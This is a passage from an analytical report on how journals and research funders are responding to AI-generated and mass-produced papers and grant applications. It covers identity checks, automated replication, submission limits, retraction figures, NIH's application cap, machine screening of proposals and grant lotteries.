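Identity checks are more useful against authors who do not exist. More than 7,000 journals now collect ORCIDs, according to STM's report, and some publishers also require an institutional email address and a link to the author's page on a university website. An ORCID alone proves little, since anyone can register one. But requiring a university address would have stopped the rewritten papers that Hong received under invented names, or at least forced whoever submitted them to claim a less prestigious affiliation.

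The same checks can protect professors whose names appear on papers they did not write. If a journal emails every listed author at an address it has found independently, a professor can object before publication. This works only if the journal is trying to prevent false authorship, and the fake journals that used the names of Stanford professors had added those names themselves.

Reviewers need checking too, because many journals let authors suggest them. A fraudster can suggest a real expert but give an email address the fraudster controls, then write a favourable review. Some publishers therefore monitor reviews for signs of manipulation and, before accepting a paper, check that its reviews were substantive.

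Retired academics, independent scholars and researchers at institutions without their own email systems have the most trouble with these rules. A publisher could verify their identity another way, such as by video call, but that would take staff time. In June 2026 STM still listed identity verification as a tool in development, and it has not published figures on how many false identities the existing checks have caught. Identity checks would not have stopped Diederik Stapel, who published invented data under his own name.

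### Papers from public datasets

Mass-produced papers usually have real authors and often real data, so publishers have tried restricting the type of paper instead. Two sources of health data have become notorious for formulaic articles. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) records Americans' diets, blood tests and illnesses, and the Global Burden of Disease study estimates illness and death by cause and country. Anyone can download the data and test whether one factor is correlated with one illness. With 50 factors and 40 illnesses, an author could write 2,000 papers with the same layout.

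STM's report includes an anonymous case study of a publisher that received a sudden surge of such papers, which it called "fast-turn science". The publisher had no policy for them, so its staff wrote one that set out how authors must validate their results and what quality the journals expected. They then began rejecting papers that fell short before sending them to reviewers, and tracked whether submission patterns and quality changed. The interviewee considered the policy a success, but the report includes no numbers, so we can't tell how many papers it stopped or how many of those were good.

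Social science has large public surveys, including the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey, and AI agents can already download data of this kind. Requiring validation on a second dataset would be a reasonable test for a chance finding. Banning papers based on a particular survey would be much cruder, and would mainly hurt doctoral students and researchers in poorer countries, who often use public data because they can't pay for their own.

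Publishers also need to ask where a public dataset came from. Adrian Barnett, who studies research integrity at Queensland University of Technology, found that 135 published papers had used three doubtful datasets from Kaggle, a website where anyone can post data. He told Kovac (2026), in *Fake papers, flawed research and AI*, that many journals and researchers do not ask questions. Researchers who use such datasets may have done nothing dishonest, but their evidence could still be fictional.

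### Submission fees and limits

A fee for each submission would make mass production more expensive. Many finance and economics journals already charge one. At $100 per manuscript, submitting the finance pipeline's 380 papers would cost $38,000. Good papers are often rejected several times, though, and an author who succeeds at the fifth journal would pay $500, which is a minor expense for a professor with a research budget but a large one for a doctoral student in Nigeria. Waivers would help, but a fraudster could claim one by inventing an author in a poor country.

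*Organization Science*'s task force suggested a fee that rises with each manuscript an author has under review. This would spare people who submit rarely, but it would be less effective against a paper mill, which sells authorship to many customers who may each submit only once. A limit on submissions per person has the same weakness, and neither measure works if one person can open several accounts. There is no good evidence yet of how these measures affect journals. The closest is arXiv's limit of two papers a month, which did not reduce total submissions in its first month.

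### Rerunning the analysis

Social science journals have a more promising check, because so much of their research consists of data and code. After a journal conditionally accepts a paper, the journal's data editor, or someone the editor employs, asks the author for a replication package containing the data, the code and instructions. The data editor runs the code on another computer and compares the output with the numbers in the paper. If they differ, or the code doesn't run, the author has to fix the problem before publication.

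Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, distinguish rules that require authors to deposit their replication files from rules that require someone to run them. The three leading political science journals introduced both kinds in stages. The *American Journal of Political Science* required deposits from 2012 and in 2015 hired an outside organisation, the Odum Institute, to verify them. The *Journal of Politics* moved to depositing files in 2015 and started its own verification around 2021. The *American Political Science Review* changed its guidelines in 2016 and began verifying files several years later.

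Checking a paper by hand is slow, often for trivial reasons. The code may depend on a folder that exists only on the author's laptop, or on an old version of a program. Xu and Yang built an automated workflow and tested it on 384 quantitative papers that the three journals published between 2010 and 2025, eight per journal per year.

The workflow downloads the replication package linked in the paper, fixes folder names, installs missing software, and runs the code. It then looks in the output for the coefficients reported in the paper's regression tables. It rounds the output to the same number of decimals as the paper, so 0.4187 matches a reported 0.42. Claude coordinates the steps and interprets error messages, but ordinary statistical programs do all the calculations, so the model cannot make up a result.

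The workflow took less than four minutes, without human help, to process one test paper on vote buying in Colombia. It matched 31 of the paper's 35 coefficients. The other four depended on survey data that the author was not free to share.

Results for the whole sample were surprisingly good when the files existed:

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| Every coefficient in the main regression tables matched | 237 |
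| Files available, but some coefficients did not match | 14 |
| Data restricted | 24 |
| No replication package | 109 |
| Total | 384 |

Of the 251 papers with usable data and code, 94.4% were fully reproducible, ten of them only after the workflow repaired coding errors. In estimates weighted to represent everything the journals published, the share of reproducible papers rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted the new transparency rules to 79.8% afterwards.

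Xu and Yang conclude that active verification, not just the duty to deposit files, drove this improvement. AJPS, which verified earliest, had the highest rate under the new rules, at 84.4%, compared with 81.2% at JOP and 73.0% at APSR. But the uncertainty ranges for AJPS and APSR overlap, and most failures in the sample came from missing packages, which a well-enforced deposit rule would also prevent. Verification may matter mainly because authors know that somebody will notice if they submit an empty folder.

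The workflow also does not compare standard errors, which are needed to judge whether a result is statistically significant, or check figures and descriptive tables. When a paper's code produces hundreds of coefficients, a reported value could occasionally match the wrong regression by chance. A data editor would still need to look at the output, but could focus on the results that matter most.

Faster checks could also happen earlier. Journals usually verify a paper after reviewers have approved it, because checking by hand takes too long to do for manuscripts that will be rejected. If a check takes minutes of computer time, a journal could run it on submission and send reviewers only the papers that pass. An author who had made up a table without any data, as the 2021 hoaxers did, would then have to produce a data file before the paper reached reviewers.

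Once the code runs, a journal can test how fragile a result is. Xu and Yang's workflow re-estimated eight versions of the vote-buying result, leaving out one municipality at a time. The most stable estimate never moved by more than 2%, but the least stable, which used only 296 observations, moved by up to 65%. Checks like this could expose some results that an author found by trying many analyses. They would miss others, because a chance pattern can be spread evenly across a dataset.

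The burden falls mainly on authors with confidential data, such as tax records or a company's personnel files, which they may have no right to share. Xu and Yang suggest that a verifier could run the code remotely inside a secure system. The agency or company that owns the data would have to agree, and a small journal may not have the staff to arrange it.

### What rerunning code can't show

Suppose an author submits a file with 1,200 rows and code that produces a coefficient of 0.42. Rerunning the code on that file will give 0.42 whether the rows came from 1,200 voters or the author had a model generate them, because it tests only the steps between the file and the table. A paper based on one of the doubtful Kaggle datasets could also be reproducible.

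Journals can close part of this gap when someone other than the author holds the original data. For election results or census figures, a data editor could download the data from the official source and run the author's code on it. For a commercial survey, the company could send the raw responses directly to the journal, which would stop the author from inventing or altering rows. Journals wouldn't need to do this for every paper. They could check a random sample, as tax authorities do, provided that authors didn't know in advance who would be selected.

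### What qualitative researchers could show

All 384 papers in Xu and Yang's sample were quantitative. A study based on interviews or archives has no code to run, so a data editor has to check claims against their sources.

Historians already have a fairly good way to let others check their sources. An author can photograph a document and give the archive and box number, and another historian can go and see the original. A journal could ask for photographs of the documents that support the most important claims, without requiring the author to publish a whole collection.

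Interviews are harder to verify because researchers often promise participants anonymity. An author could give the editor a list of the date, place and length of each interview, along with longer extracts that show whether each quotation was taken out of context. A language model could invent all of this, but the list would give an investigator facts to check against travel receipts or an ethics office's file.

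Spot checks of interview recordings would be a stronger safeguard. Suppose six of a paper's 30 quotations are invented. If a trusted person asks for the recordings behind five quotations chosen at random, there is about a 30% chance that all five will be genuine and the fraud will be missed. Checking ten quotations lowers that chance to about 7%. Recordings can also be faked, so it would be even better if the university that approved the study contacted a few interviewees on the journal's behalf.

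Even a confidential check can endanger interviewees who are dissidents or undocumented migrants, and some would refuse to talk if they knew a stranger might later hear the recording. Journals should not reject such research for lack of recordings. They might instead accept weaker evidence and tell readers what they could verify.

### Retraction

COPE's 2025 guidelines recommend retracting a paper if nobody can verify who wrote it, or if it involves paper mill fraud, fictitious authors or undisclosed use of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. An editor therefore no longer has to prove that the data are false if the author does not exist.

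The clause on undisclosed AI use is much harder to apply. Taken literally, it could cover a sound paper whose author forgot to mention that a chatbot had polished the introduction. So few authors disclose AI use that a publisher enforcing the clause strictly would have to consider retracting many ordinary papers. Applying it makes more sense when the hidden AI use affects whether readers can trust the evidence.

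Retraction is also slow. According to STM's report, a clear case of plagiarism may take weeks, but a dispute involving several authors or a university investigation can take months or years. According to STM's June summary, there were 2,227 retractions in 2025, up from 1,715 in 2020. Over the same period, the number of articles, reviews and conference papers grew from 4.4 million to 6.3 million, so the rate fell slightly, from about 3.9 to 3.5 retractions per 10,000 publications. A publisher sometimes retracts hundreds of papers at once, so single years can mislead, but the figures don't suggest that retraction is catching up with AI-generated fakes.

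### Whether publishers want fewer papers

Critics doubt that publishers will reject enough papers, because many of them earn a fee for each one they accept. The researchers He and Bu found that AI-written text had grown faster in journals that publish most of their articles open access, and suggested that quick reviews and author fees might increase the risk. This is weak evidence of a profit motive, because the journals also differ in their subjects and in where their authors come from, and a paper with AI-written text is not necessarily bad.

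Publishers reply that they are spending heavily on the problem and cannot solve it alone. Some have integrity teams of more than 100 people, according to STM (2026). Chris Graf of Springer Nature, who chairs STM's research integrity committee, said that lasting solutions also require reforms to "evaluation systems that create pressure to publish at any cost". Much of the publishers' work is invisible because a fake they stop before publication never becomes a scandal, as Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) also noted.

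Publishers are right that they did not create the demand for publications, and a journal that prints too many fakes can lose its reputation and its authors. But most of the evidence for their efforts comes from a report that their own association commissioned, based on interviews with 18 experts from 13 organisations. Publishers also still have a financial incentive to accept papers. A submission fee would weaken that incentive, because the publisher would earn money for assessing every paper, including those it rejected.

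## What funders have changed

Funders earn nothing from the applications they accept, so they don't share the publishers' financial conflict of interest. But they add to the demand for papers, because universities value people who win grants, and grant panels look at applicants' publications. Funders also receive machine-written text. Reviewers have even less to check in a grant proposal than in a manuscript, because the study hasn't been done yet.

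### The NIH limit

Since 25 September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one investigator. NIH funds health research and most social scientists apply elsewhere, but its rule is a useful test of whether a limit works. NIH (2025) wrote that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. NIH counts an application in the year its advisory council is due to consider it, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*.

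NIH also refuses applications if AI "substantially developed" the whole text or any section. It did not define "substantially", and it allows AI for limited tasks. NIH says it uses the latest detection technology, but detectors can't separate permitted help from forbidden drafting, since even light AI editing can trigger a flag. If NIH discovers the AI use after making an award, it can refer the case to the federal Office of Research Integrity, disallow costs, or suspend or end the grant. Universities have added their own checks. The University of California, San Francisco, requires investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop their application, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. This relies on investigators' honesty, but it is easier to punish someone for a false certification than for a suspicious writing style.

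The limit of six applications was unlikely to reduce the total by much. Only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). For example, if 13 of 1,000 applicants sent ten applications each and the others sent two each, the limit would remove 52 of the 2,104 applications, or 2.5%.

The number of applications has since reached a record. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports that NIH reviewed 33,640 applications for its May 2026 council. By September it had more than 35,000 under review for January 2027, and the deadlines for small business grants had not yet passed. Most review panels now discuss 30–35% of applications instead of about half. NIH introduced this measure to catch up on meetings missed during a 2025 lapse in government funding, and kept it because of the number of applications. The lapse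 may have moved some applications between rounds, so the figures don't show how many NIH would have received without the limit, but they suggest that a few investigators with 40 applications each were a small part of the problem.

### AI text and the ideas in proposals

Before the NIH rule, proposals to NIH with more AI text seem to have done slightly better. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, studied proposals from two large US universities to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which also funds social science. They had about 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 public awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). They estimated how many sentences in an abstract a model had modified by comparing the abstract's vocabulary with that of human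 abstracts from 2021 and machine-rewritten versions of them.

The researchers then compared proposals by the same investigator. Those with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) were about 4 percentage points more likely to receive NIH funding than those with low involvement (the 25th percentile). They found no significant difference at NSF. At both agencies, proposals with more AI text were more similar to work the agency had recently funded. Among funded proposals, those with high AI involvement ranked lower in distinctiveness than those with low involvement, by about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH.

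A model's bland wording doesn't seem to explain this, because having a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts barely changed how distinctive they were. Qian and colleagues did not show that AI caused the shift, despite the Times Higher Education headline. Investigators may instead use AI more for safe projects than for unusual ones. NIH awards with more AI text produced about 5% more early publications, but not significantly more highly cited ones.

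### More applications for fewer grants

Funding applications have also increased outside health research. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) collected figures from 12 funders. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024 and 57% between 2022 and 2025, so they grew by about a third between 2024 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for postdoctoral fellowships at the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

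The proposals also looked better. Only 5% fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). ChatGPT did not exist for most of that period, so some of the improvement may predate it. Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part in the growth but say they can't yet determine how much.

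The European Research Council (ERC), which funds all subjects, received 4,807 applications for its Starting Grants for early-career researchers in the round that closed in October 2025. A third were in the social sciences and humanities (ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025)). A year later it received 7,710, an increase of 60%, but it had also extended eligibility from seven years after the doctorate to ten. After a budget cut, it expects to fund 373 of these applications, or 4.8% (Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026)).

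Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, are a better comparison because that change did not affect them. Applications rose 37% in two years, but only 3.9% in the second year (ERC, 2026), which doesn't look like the result of steadily accelerating AI use.

Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which includes the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), rose by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. The drop in grants alone would have doubled the number of applications per grant, even without AI.

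### Rules for applicants and reviewers

Most funders outside NIH allow applicants to use AI more freely:

| Funder | Applicants | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | No application or section that AI substantially developed | No AI for critiques |
| NSF | Responsible for accuracy and originality; disclosure encouraged | No proposal text in unapproved AI tools |
| UKRI, including ESRC | No section generated without human involvement; expected to disclose substantive use | AI only to polish language, without entering any part of the application |
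| Wellcome, a private health research foundation | No section generated without human involvement; must disclose substantive use | AI only for side tasks, without entering the application |

The UKRI and Wellcome rules come from UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* and Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*. Both count generating hypotheses, code or an abstract as substantive use, but not translating text or improving its English. The European Commission's guidelines also ask researchers to be open about substantial use and advise against relying on AI to evaluate proposals. The ERC holds applicants fully responsible for their text, whatever help they had.

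At UKRI and Wellcome, disclosing AI use doesn't affect the assessment, and UKRI forbids assessors to speculate about it. Applicants who disclose it therefore risk less than authors at SocArXiv, where admitting to generated text can get a paper rejected. But the ban on text produced "without human involvement" is easy to get around, since anyone can edit a few sentences. Rees told a League of European Research Universities webinar that stricter bans can't be enforced either, because detectors produce too many false positives (Times Higher Education, *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, 2026).

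A ban on invented references is more practical, because a funder can prove that a reference doesn't exist. An applicant who invents the literature on a question also gives the funder good reason to doubt the rest of the application. UKRI, Wellcome and five other British funders and associations included such a ban in the June 2026 revision of the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*.

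### Screening by machine

The same funders said that they don't use generative AI to make funding decisions. But in September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications in a cybersecurity competition before anyone read them. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE, which ran the competition, agreed to reassess all the rejected applications after a backlash.

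*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) provides some evidence on how well such screening would work in social science. In the study, six models scored 2,267 applications to ESRC and its engineering counterpart. The best model's scores correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Agreement was much higher among panel members (0.38) than between the model and panel members (0.14).

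Yusuf suggests that models might help identify the weakest proposals or replace one of several reviewers. Using a model to reject half the applications would be much riskier. If the scores follow bell curves, a model with a correlation of 0.26 would discard about 40% of the proposals that reviewers had put in the top half, compared with 50% for a coin toss. CRANE may have used a better system, and the models Yusuf tested are not the strongest available.

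UKRI (2026) announced eight measures in September. It plans to test AI on past applications and compare its conclusions with the original decisions before using it on new ones. Other measures include having staff reject weak applications, holding interviews for higher-risk awards, and making more use of "distributed peer review", which ESRC has tried and in which applicants assess each other's proposals. If each applicant reviews five proposals, every proposal gets five reviews, however many people apply. Applicants could have a model write their reviews, although UKRI forbids it, but they would find it harder to get through an interview about a study they didn't design.

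### Judging the person instead of the proposal

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to give less weight to the written proposal and more to the record of the investigator and team. They also suggest using AI to profile applicants by measures such as publication impact and "collaborative reach". These changes would reduce the value of a generated proposal but could make a fake paper more valuable. A researcher who had bought authorship from a paper mill, or gained citations from invented papers on a preprint server, would look stronger in such a profile. An AI system could check the application against the published record but would find no discrepancy if the record itself were false.

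An applicant's track record also partly reflects earlier luck. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, cite a 2018 Dutch study of early-career applicants with nearly identical review scores. Over eight years, those who just won a grant received more than twice as much later funding as those who just missed. Some of those who missed had stopped applying, and the study did not find that research done with the first grant explained the gap. Trattner and LaRosa accept that experience matters, but propose small preparation grants for people who have a good question and no data yet. Rees and Wilsdon also recognise the problem and suggest ring-fenced money.

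### Fewer papers and narrative CVs

Funders can also stop rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), drafted in 2012, asks funders and universities not to judge research by the journal it appeared in. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), formed in 2022, commit to relying mainly on expert judgement instead of metrics. These commitments are voluntary, and a university can sign them while its departments still count articles. DORA also runs a discussion group for funders and in 2026 prepared a guide that covers AI, according to its *Navigating AI in funding* (2026).

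Since 2010, the German Research Foundation has limited how many publications applicants may list. If a panel considers only five papers, an author with five good ones gains nothing from adding 20 mass-produced ones. That would remove much of the reward for the mass production that publication counts seem to encourage at business schools. The limit does less against fabrication, because an invented study with a striking result could be one of the five. It also works only if somebody reads the papers. Five from each of the ERC's 7,710 applicants would be 38,550 papers, and panels without time to read them might go back to judging by the journal's name.

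In a narrative CV, applicants describe their contributions in prose. UKRI's version has sections on ideas, helping other people develop, the research community and wider society. Applicants can get credit for training students or building a dataset, so they need fewer papers to look accomplished. But a language model can turn a thin record into a persuasive story within seconds, and UKRI's rules allow help with drafting. Trials of the format have mostly collected applicants' and reviewers' opinions, which can't show whether it selects better researchers. The format would be more useful if panels confirmed a few claims, for example by asking a former student about the supervision described.

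### Drawing lots

When reviewers can't reliably rank the good proposals, a funder can reject the weak ones and draw lots among the rest. Suppose 50 proposals pass and there is money for ten. If the funder ranks them, one more publication could move an applicant from 11th place to 10th and win the grant. In a lottery, all 50 applicants have a 20% chance, so an extra paper helps only someone who would otherwise have been rejected before the draw.

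Generated proposals could undermine a lottery too. If each proposal's odds stayed at one in five, someone with ten acceptable proposals in the draw would have about an 89% chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A lottery therefore needs a limit on proposals per person, like the NIH rule or the ERC's 2027 rule, which normally allows one proposal per applicant (University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*).

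The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022 and reported a more diverse group of winners than in earlier years, though other changes could have contributed. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for one type of exploratory grant since 2013. Of the applicants surveyed, 63% found this acceptable, but only 40% supported lotteries for other grants. Neither result shows whether lotteries reduce the number of fake papers.

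### Paying for checks

Funders can also pay people to check published results. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private US funder, supported a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. In 2015 the team reported that 36% of the replications were statistically significant, compared with 97% of the originals. Most of the failures probably had nothing to do with fraud, but an author who expects somebody to repeat a study has less to gain from inventing it. In October, NIH announced a rigour and reproducibility programme called R3PEATS and plans for an office to study how research works, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026).

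Replication is slow and not always possible. Requiring researchers to deposit their data is cheaper. ESRC grant holders have to offer theirs to the UK Data Service, a national archive, and ESRC can withhold the final payment if they don't. As with journals' data checks, a researcher could submit an invented file. But a funder can also examine how the researcher spent the grant, and ask for the invoice if the money went on a survey.

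Funders' penalties can be more severe than a retraction. If an investigation upholds an allegation of AI-related misconduct in an application or review, UKRI can indefinitely bar the person from applying, end their funding and reclaim unspent money. These powers matter less to someone who buys a paper for a promotion and never applies for a grant.
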